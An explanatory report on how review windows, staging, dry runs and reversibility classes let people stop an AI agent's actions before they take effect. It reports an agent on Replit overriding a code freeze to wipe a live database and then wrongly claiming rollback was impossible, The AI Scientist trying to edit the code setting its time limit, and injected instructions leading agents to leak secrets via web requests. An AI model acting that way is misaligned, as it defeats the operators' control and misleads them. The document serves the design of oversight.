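# How much delay oversight can put between an AI agent's decision and its real-world effect

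## What happens between an agent's decision and its effect

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a command line, a payment service or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent can delete a database record, pay out money or email a customer, often within seconds of deciding to. The people who run agents can delay an action after the agent decides on it, so that a person or an automated checker has time to review it and stop it. Whether the delay protects anyone depends on how long it lasts, who is watching, and what the system does if nobody responds.

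### Tool calls, effects and commit points

A language model on its own only produces text, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, treats an agent as a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software that assembles the model's prompts, stores its passwords and runs its tools. E is the environment the system acts in, and U is the person or institution that hands over the task. The system works in a loop. The model picks a step, the harness runs it, the environment returns a result, and the model uses that result to pick the next step.

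A tool call is a single request by an agent to run a tool with given arguments. To refund a customer, for instance, the model writes a structured request that names the operation, the payment and the amount, and the harness passes it to the payment service. Nothing outside changes until the harness passes the request on. The harness is a natural place for a delay because the request is already in its exact form, and the harness rather than the model controls its release.

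An effect is a change outside the agent's working memory, such as a deleted record or a sent email. Drafting a plan does not count as an effect. The commit point is the moment after which the system can no longer cancel the effect by itself. People may still be able to repair the damage afterwards, with a backup or an apology.

A July 2025 accident, recounted in *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on approval systems for agents, shows the difference. On day nine of an eleven-day build, an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive change directly on a live database belonging to SaaStr, a company that runs a community for software founders. The user had repeatedly told the agent to freeze the code. The change erased records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that rollback was impossible, but a restore worked. The commit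 point was still the moment the database carried out the change, and no human had seen that exact change beforehand. The freeze was only an instruction, with no mechanism to make the agent wait.

### Three actions at a small firm

Suppose a small firm finds that duplicate records in its customer database caused it to charge 40 customers twice. The owner asks an agent to delete the duplicates, refund the customers and email each of them an explanation. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists all three kinds of action (deleting data, initiating financial transactions, sending communications) as irreversible, although in practice some are easier to repair than others. Each action has its own commit point. In an ordinary set-up, these points fall as follows.

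| Action | Commit point | Before it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete duplicate records | The database commits the transaction that contains the deletion | The database can roll the transaction back, and the records stay | Someone has to restore the records from a backup |
| Refund a customer | The payment provider accepts the refund request | The firm can drop the request from its own queue | The firm needs the provider's help, or has to ask the customer for the money |
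| Email a customer | The recipient's mail server accepts the message | The firm can remove the message from its outgoing queue | The firm can only send a correction |

The commit point depends on how the firm has set up its systems, and it is hard to tell from the action's name. Some customer databases hide a "deleted" record at first and purge it a month later, so the permanent loss commits at the purge. The commit point can also differ from the moment anyone feels the effect. A customer may wait several days for a refund to reach a bank account, but the firm could no longer withdraw it on its own once the provider accepted the request. The 40 refunds have 40 commit points unless the firm releases them as one batch.

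### The timeline, and the condition a window has to meet

Any action that a reviewer might stop goes through the same steps. The agent decides to act, and the system makes the proposed effect visible to a reviewer, the person or automated checker able to stop it. The reviewer notices the proposed effect and judges it. Then either the reviewer cancels it or the effect commits. The review window is the time between the proposed effect becoming visible and its commit point.

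Suppose the agent issues the call to send all 40 emails at 10:00:00 (the times here are invented). The harness queues them and, at 10:00:05, shows the office manager the text and the recipients. The emails will leave at 10:05:05, so she has 300 seconds to review them. She notices the alert at 10:03:00. By 10:04:30 she has read the text and seen that it promises every customer the same amount, although the refunds differ. She presses cancel, and the queue is empty five seconds later. Noticing took 175 seconds, judging 90 and cancelling 5, for a total of 270, so she finished with 30 seconds left. If she had noticed the alert one minute later and made the same correct judgement, the cancellation would have come 30 seconds after the emails were sent.

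A review window works only if it is longer than those three times added together:

review window > time to notice + time to judge + time to cancel

The five seconds between the agent's decision and the alert do not count towards the reviewer's window. If a system holds an action for an hour but alerts the reviewer after 50 minutes, she has ten minutes to respond. The content of the alert also matters, because a line reading "clean up customer data" states the goal but not the effect. According to the UT Austin slides, a person should approve an exact proposal. Their example, a proposal to publish a make-up quiz, lists the student, the opening and closing times, a fingerprint of the questions and the conditions that must still hold when the system acts. For the firm's deletion, the equivalent would be a list of the records to be deleted.

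In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) reviewed work on people who supervise automated plants and aircraft. They reported that operators outside the control loop often respond more slowly to malfunctions than operators who are actively in control, partly because they trust reliable machines too much and their attention lapses during long monitoring. This evidence comes from industrial control and simulations, and an office manager who gets an alert on her phone is in a different position. But she also has less reason to check on an agent the better it usually performs.

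How long a reviewer takes to judge an agent's decision depends on what they have to read. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. A person would need about half an hour to read the log at 240 words a minute, even though answering the question had no real-world effect. A reviewer with a pause button must also be able to tell when to press it. Passi and Singh argue that stepping in depends on knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing what it is doing, and having real control over it.

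Cancelling is usually the shortest of the three, provided the control works and the agent cannot interfere with it. Passi and Singh recall that in tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent Sakana AI introduced in 2024, the system responded to a time limit on its experiments by trying to edit the code that set the limit. That limit was a deadline rather than a wait for review, but an agent could edit a review wait in the same way, so the timer should be kept where the agent has no permission to write.

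The times needed to notice, judge and cancel an action all vary from case to case, so a given window will be long enough for some actions and too short for others, and average times can be misleading. A manager who usually sees an alert within two minutes but takes a 45-minute lunch will miss most of the ten-minute windows that open while she is out. Batches cause a further problem. Suppose 40 refunds become visible at once, each with a ten-minute window, and the manager notices after two minutes, needs 30 seconds to judge each refund and five seconds to cancel one. She finishes judging the fifteenth at nine and a half minutes and the sixteenth just as the windows close, so 25 of the 40 refunds go out without a judgement that could have stopped them. A single control that stops the whole batch would help a great deal, because she would need to find only one bad refund among the first fifteen.

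An automated checker has to meet the same condition, but its times are much shorter. It detects an action at once and may judge it in seconds. Partnership on AI describes monitoring systems that either halt an agent or escalate to a human. When a checker escalates, the person's response time is added to its own, so a window only long enough for the checker leaves the person no time to act.

### Waiting that is not a review window

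Two other kinds of waiting resemble a review window. The first is system latency, which is waiting that nobody uses to check anything. A busy mail server might hold the firm's emails in a queue for four minutes, but if no reviewer can see or remove them there, the delay protects no one. Latency can become a review window if the firm adds an alert and a way to cancel. It can also shorten an existing review window, because a slow system delays both the alert and the cancellation.

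An undo period is the time after an effect during which someone can reverse it. If the firm's database keeps deleted records recoverable for 30 days, staff have that long to restore one, but a customer who calls in the meantime may find that the firm has no record of her. Despite its name, Gmail's "Undo Send" gives the sender a review window, because it holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it.

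### A gate that waits for a yes, and a timer that accepts a no

The review window can end in two ways. With a gate, the action waits until a reviewer approves it. With a timed veto, the action goes ahead when the timer runs out unless a reviewer has cancelled it.

At a gate, the commit point cannot arrive before the reviewer's answer, so the window is always long enough. But an absent reviewer stops the work. If the manager is away from Friday to Monday, 40 customers wait the weekend for their money. A gate also doesn't guarantee a careful answer, since she can press "approve" without reading. With a timed veto, the work continues in her absence, including any mistakes. The length of the window therefore matters far more for a timed veto, because whenever the window is too short, an unexamined effect goes through. In its 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which Passi and Singh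 quote, OpenAI promised a gate, saying the agent would request permission before actions of consequence. UT Austin goes further and tells students never to treat an unavailable operator as having given permission, which rules out the timed veto altogether for consequential actions.

Engineers drew this distinction long before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how operators and computers divide the work of controlling remote undersea vehicles. Their scale of automation has ten levels, from a human doing everything to a computer doing everything. According to Kaber and Endsley, Sheridan and Verplank built the levels by assigning five functions ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells") to either the human or the computer.

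The wording most people now quote comes from later versions of the scale. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) reprints one from a later book by Sheridan. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion "if the human approves", which is the gate. At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", which is the timed veto. At level 7 it acts, then informs the human. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an oil-industry reference page, has a shortened version that distinguishes the gate from the veto by whether the computer acts "if" the human approves or "unless" the human disapproves.

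Level 6 does not specify how long the restricted time has to be, so ten seconds and ten hours both qualify. If the window is shorter than the time the reviewer needs to notice, judge and cancel, she learns of the action too late to stop it, and a system nominally at level 6 works as if it were at level 7. Proud and his colleagues, who were designing flight software for a crewed spacecraft at NASA, developed a scale with finer divisions. It separates a veto time fixed in advance from one that depends on the context, and puts both below a level at which the computer acts, informs the human and allows an override afterwards. That last arrangement is an undo period. They also pointed out that many of the decisions on which a crew's survival depends allow only a split second, which is too little for a gate or for any veto a person could use.

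Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the whole scale because it has only one dimension, which makes every step towards automation look like a step away from human control. He proposes measuring the two separately and aiming for a high degree of both. The firm's email queue supports his point. The agent writes and addresses all 40 messages without help, but how much control the manager has over them depends on how long the window is and what she can see during it.

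### Four ways to open the gap

Designers have four main ways to separate an agent's decision from its effect, and they often combine them. Staging means doing the work in a separate copy or a queue, so that nothing outside changes until release. For example, the agent could first remove the duplicates from a copy of the customer database. A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it, for example by listing every record the deletion would remove. Two-phase commit is a protocol in which every party first guarantees that it can carry out a change, and then either all carry it out or none does. This guards against deleting a customer's record in one database while another still depends on it. A hold period is a fixed wait before the effect happens, during which a reviewer can cancel it, like the five minutes the emails spent in the queue.

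## Which effects can be undone

A review window slows down every action it covers, so operators have good reason to ask which actions could do without one. If an agent files a customer under the wrong category and someone can correct it that afternoon, five minutes of waiting beforehand achieves little. The online essay *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* builds a design on this idea. Software between the agent and its tools lets through actions that are cheap to reverse, queues those whose reversal has some cost, and blocks irreversible ones until a person approves them. In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

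1. People can repair a reversible mistake afterwards.
2. Irreversible actions are few.
3. A system can tell in advance which actions are irreversible.

If all three conditions hold, operators need to delay only the few actions the system picks out. The argument works well for a private file with a saved copy, but badly for anything an outsider sees and for steps that are harmless individually and harmful together.

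### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by their effect on the outside world. An action is reversible if another action can restore the earlier state exactly, as deleting a newly created file does. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a later action can produce a state the user accepts, as cancelling a booked ticket for a fee does. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive, as when an agent deletes unique data without a backup. Actions that only read data, such as database queries, form a separate class.

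The paper then considers what happens when a user changes a request after the agent has started. Undoing a reversible action takes as much effort as performing its inverse, which is usually little. If a compensable action conflicts with the new request, there is always some loss, and if an irreversible action does, the new request can't be met in full. A better model can't reduce this effort or loss once the agent has acted, but better tools can, such as tools that come with a prepared inverse. All of this follows from the definitions, so the hard part is deciding which class an action belongs to.

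*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes and is stricter about what counts as restoring the earlier state. It requires that someone has recorded that state in full, that whoever is responsible for the action can write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The table shows these classes beside the closest ones in the other scheme.

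| Class in Waghmare and Sufi | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent | Closest class in Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Read-only |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration, under the three conditions | Act, then notify | Reversible |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Compensable |
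| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Compensable or irreversible, depending on cost |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Never act without approval | Irreversible |

### Where compensation comes from

Database researchers worked out compensation decades before AI agents existed. A database usually locks the records that a transaction touches until the transaction finishes, so one that runs for hours holds up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into a series of short transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which commits separately and releases its locks. They called the series a saga. For each transaction, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C1 for T1 and so on. The system guarantees that either the whole series runs or, if the job stops after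 step j, the compensations run in reverse order:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Because the locks are gone, other people can act between a transaction and its compensation, so a compensation can't simply restore the old values. Garcia-Molina and Salem illustrate this with airline bookings. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, a saga adds one, and two other passengers then book. If the saga is cancelled, resetting the count to 80 would wipe out the two later bookings. The compensating transaction instead subtracts one, which leaves 82.

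Some actions are harder to compensate for. "Sagas" (1987) suggests sending a second letter to explain a problem with the first, and telling the bank to stop payment on a cheque. For a missile launch there may be nothing to do. The compensation can also fail. If it contains a bug, running it again will probably produce the same error, and the system can neither finish the job nor back out of it. "Sagas" proposes keeping a second version of the code in reserve or having a programmer fix the fault by hand, and describes the manual fix as inelegant but practical. An operator who relies on compensation instead of a review window therefore still needs a person available after the action.

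### Repairing a mistake afterwards

Repair most often goes wrong because other people keep working. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files. An agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers undid the agent's change by restoring the copy saved beforehand. This erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A more selective method compared the saved original with the later versions and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits fell on the same line, that method stopped without changing the file.

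The same problem occurred in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. Afterwards the database matched its original state, so a check that only compared before and after would have passed. In Git, a system that programmers use to track versions of their code, the undo command reversed the most recent saved change, which by then was a colleague's, and left the agent's change in place.

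If a small firm's agent deletes the wrong customer records at 10:00 and someone notices at 15:00, restoring the whole database from that morning's backup also erases every order placed since the backup. Restoring only the deleted records keeps those orders, but a restored record can conflict with a new one if a colleague has meanwhile created it for the same customer.

Undoing an action also requires a record of the earlier state. One database tool in the tests committed each update before it returned a result, so a later rollback command could not reverse it. The researchers could restore the old values only where they had saved them beforehand. Even closing a browser tab can destroy work. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not, and all three lost text typed into a richer editor. Saving the earlier state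 adds a step between decision and effect, though it may take a fraction of a second and needs no reviewer.

Restoring a saved copy does not help once information has reached someone who should not have it. As *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* points out, a user can delete a message in the workplace chat service Slack, but anyone who was online may already have read it. Undo periods also run out, as in Google Calendar, which keeps deleted events in its trash for 30 days.

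Someone also has to carry out the repair, and agents are poor at a closely related task. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents finish a job correctly after something goes wrong partway through. Despite its name, the benchmark mostly tests recovery from a lost confirmation rather than undo itself. For example, a payment service charges a customer, but the connection drops before the agent hears back. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

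The researchers ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with the fault. Their main study covered 12 workflows, two small open models and three recovery methods, for 2,880 pairs of runs. Agents completed 83.5% of the tasks without the fault. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, the run with the fault also succeeded only 46.7% of the time. When the software simply retried failed calls, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate effect.

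Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. With simple retries they recovered in 21% and 22% of the cases they could otherwise handle, although 12 workflows are too few to rank models reliably. Changing the tools so that every server recognised and ignored repeated requests raised the commercial models' recovery rate to 97.2%, with no duplicates. Without that change, the agent didn't know whether the charge had gone through, and couldn't have worked it out by reasoning better.

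Simple retries recovered about 78% of cases when the fault came before anything had changed, but none of the cases in the four workflows tested when it came halfway through a change with several parts. Sah and colleagues did not test saga-style compensation, in which each step has a prepared undo, or a fault during the compensation itself, so their results don't show how well agents would do with that method.

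Even a successful repair can leave the user worse off than an early correction. Zhai and colleagues tested this in simulated tasks, such as planning an event, where the user changed the request after the agent had already done something that conflicted with the new version. An agent that undid only the conflicting work and continued scored 3.07 out of 5 for the quality of the result. An agent that started over scored about the same, 3.17, but discarded 11.4 finished steps per run instead of 0.8. An agent that knew the final request from the start scored 3.79. A reviewer who corrects an action before its commit point puts the agent in a position much like that of the agent that knew the final request from the start.

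### How many actions are irreversible

The share of effects that can be undone depends on whether one counts tools or uses of them. Waghmare and Sufi examined 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and classified 115 of them (21%) as irreversible. Most of the others only read data, so irreversible tools make up 57% of the 203 that change something.

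Irreversible actions make up a much smaller share when measured by calls, because agents read far more often than they write. Anthropic has estimated that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 500 calls a day would take about four irreversible actions, which one person could easily review.

It is easy to confuse the share of an agent's tools that are reversible with the share of its actions that are. Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that either only read or are exactly reversible. They infer that an agent with a ratio of 0.8 will take, on average, at least 20 hard-to-undo actions in 100 steps. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with four reading tools and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.8, but it might make one payment in 100 steps, or none.

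Few calls seem to be irreversible, but counting them doesn't measure how much harm each one does. The single payment could matter more than the other 99 steps combined. The count also depends on someone having labelled every call correctly.

### Telling the class in advance

How reversible an action is sometimes depends on events that have not happened yet. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent. Every step costs one unit, except returning an item, which costs ten. The agent can always undo adding an item to the cart for one unit. Getting back to a full cart after placing the order costs more. If the item hasn't shipped, the agent has to cancel, search again and add the item again, for a total of three units. If the item has shipped, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, which brings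 the total to twelve. The item may also sell out each time the agent tries to add it, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

They therefore distinguish two meanings of "reversible". An action is weakly reversible within a budget if every outcome has a possible route back that stays within the budget, even if taking it depends on luck. It is strongly reversible if the agent can get back within the budget whatever happens. They suggest that an agent may need human approval for any action that lacks an acceptable guarantee of strong reversibility. By this test, placing the order needs review, but adding to the cart does not.

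In practice, most systems would rely on labels, which are unreliable. Tool makers often attach hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes and compared them with the labels in their registry. The two differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. Of these, 20 needed approval according to the registry but not the hints, and 41 needed it according to the hints but not the registry.

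The registry's ratings are also uncertain. The researchers drafted it with AI assistance, and one of them later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Agreement was lowest for the tools that the registry called restorable, which an agent may use first and report afterwards. The reviewer kept that label for one of 31. There was only one reviewer, who was not independent, but the result suggests that people call an action restorable before they have thought about who else might see it or who would have to undo it.

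*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate based on reversibility. Before an agent changed anything, the gate searched for a sequence of steps that would undo the change, using a table of undo steps written by hand. It scored the sequence by its weakest step and blocked the action if the score was too low. The test covered six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, four of them in the airline tasks. Stronger models often did worse with the gate. In the shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

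These scores measure task completion, not how much harm the gate prevented. But customers often want actions that can't be cleanly undone, and a gate that refuses all of them will fail those customers. If the gate held such an action for review instead, a reviewer could at least approve it.

Labelling calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent can leak a secret by reading a private file and then visiting a web page, because the visit sends a request to whoever runs the page, and the address can include text from the file. Each call on its own looks like reading, which changes nothing.

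Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for judging which actions can be undone on 2,158 recorded agent runs, all with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29. Requiring approval before every write would have paused 18 of the 29. Their rule also treats any call that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. It would have paused all 29, but when the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading instead of possible leaks, the total fell back to 18.

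The extra protection added few approval requests: across 1,209 runs with no attack, the rule required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule. But a pause protects people only if a reviewer then refuses the action, and nobody was reviewing these recordings. The figures are also evidence that sorting actions by reversibility won't spare reviewers most of the work. Both rules required approval about 1.6 times per run, so the detailed classification did not reduce requests compared with requiring approval before every write. Most of these runs came from customer service tests, where a typical write changes someone's booking or order. An agent that mainly edits private files with saved copies would probably need approval less often.

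### The firm's three actions

The firm can use these definitions to classify its deletion, refunds and emails, but the class of each depends on the circumstances and sometimes on the kind of mistake.

| Action | Class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete duplicate records | Reversible, if the firm has saved the records and its own staff can put them back | Without a saved copy, the deletion is irreversible |
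| Refund a customer | Compensable if the refund is too small, because the firm can pay the difference | If it is too large, the firm depends on the customer or the provider, so the mistake is hard to recover from |
| Email a customer | Compensable if a correction repairs the mistake, such as a wrong amount | If the email reveals another customer's details, it is irreversible |

The two schemes differ on the email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible because the recipient can't unread it. Which class is right depends on what is wrong with the message. But the firm has to choose before it knows what the mistake is, or whether there is one, so the stricter class is the safer basis for deciding on a delay. The same reasoning applies to the refunds.

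The owner could therefore save the duplicate records and let the agent delete them at once, as long as someone checks the result before the saved copy expires. The refunds and the emails still need a review window, and the emails should go last. If the manager finds a wrong refund while the emails are still queued, she can correct the amount before any customer reads it.

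## Staging and dry runs

The firm's refunds and emails need a review window, which is useful only if the manager has something exact to review. Staging provides this by doing the work without releasing it to the outside world, and a dry run provides it by predicting what the work would do.

Staging and dry runs differ in what the reviewer's approval triggers. If the agent has staged 40 emails in a queue, approval sends customers the same text the reviewer read. If a dry run has predicted which records a deletion would remove, approval starts the actual deletion, which won't match the prediction if the database has changed in the meantime.

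Staging and dry runs delay an agent's action only if the operator puts a gate or a timed veto before the release. Without one, an agent can stage its work in a queue and release it a second later, before anyone could review it.

Some services have features that make staging easy. As *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* points out, an agent can save a Gmail message as a draft, schedule a Slack message for later or mark a calendar event as tentative. For a service with no such feature, the operator has to build a queue that holds each request until someone approves it.

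### Gradual rollout reaches real users

Software companies often use "staged" differently, to describe a gradual rollout in which they release a change to a few users, watch what happens and then widen the release. This limits how many people a mistake reaches, but the effects on the first few are real. If the firm refunds two customers the wrong amount and waits a day before paying the other 38, the error has still affected those two.

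CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, showed in 2024 how much damage an update can do without a staged rollout. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July that crashed Windows machines, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The news site The Stack put the number of affected machines at over 8.5 million. The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the update, but restoring the others took much longer, with about 99% of Windows sensors (CrowdStrike's program on each machine) back online by 29 July.

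Testing in a separate copy reveals only the faults that the tests trigger. CrowdStrike had tested the feature behind the update on a separate set of computers in March, and four earlier updates that used it had worked. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. The tests and earlier updates did not reveal this fault because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read it. One of the July updates required a particular value there, and the program read past the end of its data and crashed.

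The company already released new versions of the program gradually, starting with its own staff, but it didn't do this for the smaller content updates. It has since started sending those to successively larger groups of machines, waiting after each group to collect data. The July fault would probably have shown up quickly in a small first group, because a routine message from the operating system was enough to cause the crash. Other faults take longer to appear. If customers only notice a wrong refund on their monthly statements, waiting a day after the first two refunds won't reveal the error.

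### How Cordon stages a whole task

Staging a single email is easy, but some harms, such as the leak of a secret, build up over several steps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and stages everything the agent does for a task. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises the failures, writes a repair note and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. The message may pass on the key.

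1. **Shadow copy.** Cordon saves the repair note in a separate version of the agent's workspace. The agent can read the note in later steps, but the real files stay as they were.
2. **Outbox.** The Slack message waits in a queue for external actions. Its entry records the destination, the content, the approval status and an identifier that helps to prevent Cordon from sending it twice.
3. **Record of origins.** Cordon notes that the summary came from the log and the message from the summary. It can therefore trace the message back to the secret even if the agent has reworded everything.
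4. **Validation.** Cordon checks the staged changes, the outbox and the record of origins together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy. One rule forbids sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised destination.
5. **Release or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. If it fails, Cordon discards both. It can also hold an action until a person approves it, and the approval then covers only that action, that destination and a set period.

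Local changes and messages have different commit points. Cordon can apply all the file changes together, but once it releases a message, it can only keep a record for later compensation. If the system crashes partway through, Cordon resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which the effects of each cycle of work spread only after validation.

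In the firm's case, a check on the whole task could compare the amount promised in each email with the corresponding pending refund. The manager found that kind of mismatch when she read the queued emails. But the firm would need extra engineering, because Cordon's shadow copy holds files rather than the contents of a customer database.

### What Cordon's tests measured

Chen and colleagues built their own test suite of 45 risky workflows by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, such as mass deletion or sending out a disguised secret. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of the existing defences, including tool rules, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 before the commit point, detected five afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

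The 14 is a total across nine defences, each tested on five cases, so it doesn't show how many cases the defences would stop if combined. Cordon's perfect score also calls for some caution, because the researchers wrote both the system's rules and the cases, and the risks closely match what the rules forbid. All 45 workflows were harmful, so software that blocked everything would have scored just as well.

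Two benchmarks of ordinary tasks help rule that out. On a subset of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 100% either way. Cordon evidently lets normal work through, but these scores don't show how often it would stop a legitimate action that looks dangerous, such as the firm deleting many records at once.

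The unprotected agent took an average of 25.55 seconds per workflow. With Cordon and a policy of approving every request, the average rose 23% to 31.35 seconds. With a policy of rejecting risky actions, it fell to 23.64 seconds because many runs ended early. Excluding the wait for approval, runs with Cordon were about a quarter faster than unprotected ones, which implies that approval took only 12 or 13 seconds per workflow. The firm's manager needed 265 seconds to notice and judge the emails, so with her as the reviewer, the average workflow would take nearly five minutes. All of these workflows were risky, so the timings don't show how much delay Cordon adds to ordinary work.

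In 15 trials, Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back a failed step, and the task could continue correctly every time. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences behind, and the task could not continue in any trial. Adding Git's clean-up command raised the successes to 12 of 15, and the other three trials failed because file permissions had changed. Cordon rolls back quickly because it only has to discard a copy of the workspace. However, it has to make that copy before running a command, and larger workspaces take longer to copy.

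These guarantees hold only if the agent's actions go through Cordon and Cordon can observe what they change. If a plugin writes directly to an online service, the change bypasses both the shadow copy and the outbox. Cordon either blocks such tools or records that an effect occurred outside its control.

### A printed plan and a trial run

Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and databases from a written description, has a widely used dry run called "plan". According to the documentation page *terraform plan command*, it reads the current state of the real resources, compares it with the description and proposes changes that would make them match. Terraform makes no changes until someone runs a second command, "apply". In the printed plan, which Mintlify illustrates, a plus sign marks a resource that Terraform will create, a tilde marks one it will update, and a minus sign marks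 one it will destroy. The user can also save the plan to a file, and HashiCorp explains that if they apply that file, Terraform performs only the changes listed in it.

A database allows a different method, a trial run. The agent opens a transaction, makes the change, looks at the result and rolls the transaction back. The documentation for PostgreSQL, a common database system, recommends this for EXPLAIN ANALYZE, a command that executes a statement and reports how it performs. An agent that mistook the command for a preview and used it on a deletion without a rollback would delete the records.

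Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm's agent proposes to delete every customer record that shares an email address with an older one. A printed plan lists 43 records. The owner expected 40, and the manager finds that three belong to relatives who share an email address. A trial run shows the same 43 deletions but also 61 missing orders, because a database rule deletes a customer's orders along with the customer. The plan would include those orders only if the tool that made it took the rule into account.

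| Action | Printed plan | Trial run, then rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete duplicate records | 43 customer records, listed by name | The same 43 records and 61 orders deleted with them |
| Refund 40 customers | Each customer, each amount and the total | Changes to the firm's own accounts, but no response from the payment provider |
| Email 40 customers | Each recipient and the text | The firm's record of each email, but no delivery, because nobody can roll back a sent email |

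*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, software that automatically compares what someone approved with what a database change does. In the paper's example, an application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from pending to paid. The update also sets off a trigger, a rule that runs automatically after a change, which adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch makes the update in an open transaction, records every change, finds the notification and rolls everything back. If the changes match the approval, it commits the same transaction that it checked. This method is staging rather than a dry run because the work happens only once.

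The researchers tested EffectMatch on three database tasks and introduced hidden extra changes, missing rows or altered values in 27 runs. A rule that checked only the submitted command let all 27 commit, while EffectMatch stopped all 27. Both let the correct runs through. But EffectMatch needs an exact description of the right result in advance, which the researchers wrote for these tasks. To write one for the deletion, the firm would have to know which records are duplicates, and finding them is a large part of the job it gave the agent.

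An open transaction also suits a software reviewer better than a human one. In tests on 18 business tasks run in a local simulator, EffectMatch added a median delay of about one millisecond. In PostgreSQL, however, it locks the relevant tables until the transaction ends, so if the manager took ten minutes to review the deletion, her colleagues could not update a customer record in that time. For a human reviewer, the firm would do better to save a list of the changes, roll back and run the deletion again after she approves it. This is a dry run again, with the risk that the data changes between the first run and the second.

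### A model's guess at the outcome

Some agent designs also use the term "dry run" for a language model's prediction. *Dry-Run*, a programming tutorial, asks a model to propose a command, predict its effects and rate from 1 to 5 how irreversible it is. For a command to delete every user who signed up more than 30 days ago, the model predicted that about 1,000 rows would be deleted, a number it invented without looking at any database. It also rated emailing 50 customers as easier to reverse than adding a line to a private notes file. The tutorial notes that the ratings are inconsistent and suggests instead running the action in a sandbox or in a transaction that rolls back.

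The model was Llama 3.3, which is now old, but no model can count rows it can't access. Even a model with access may have too much to read. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the real state of a system may not fit into a prompt, so whoever prepares the prompt may leave out the detail that decides the outcome.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measured how well models predict the results of an agent's actions, using 2,170 examples with known real outcomes. The best model, which its developers had trained for this purpose, averaged 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities scored. Newer models may do better, but the scoring was also lenient about content that already existed in the environment, such as a file the agent had not created. Any plausible answer counted, because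 a simulator has no access to the real content. That is reasonable for training agents in a simulator, but for the manager, a plausible wrong count could be worse than none, since nothing about it would make her check.

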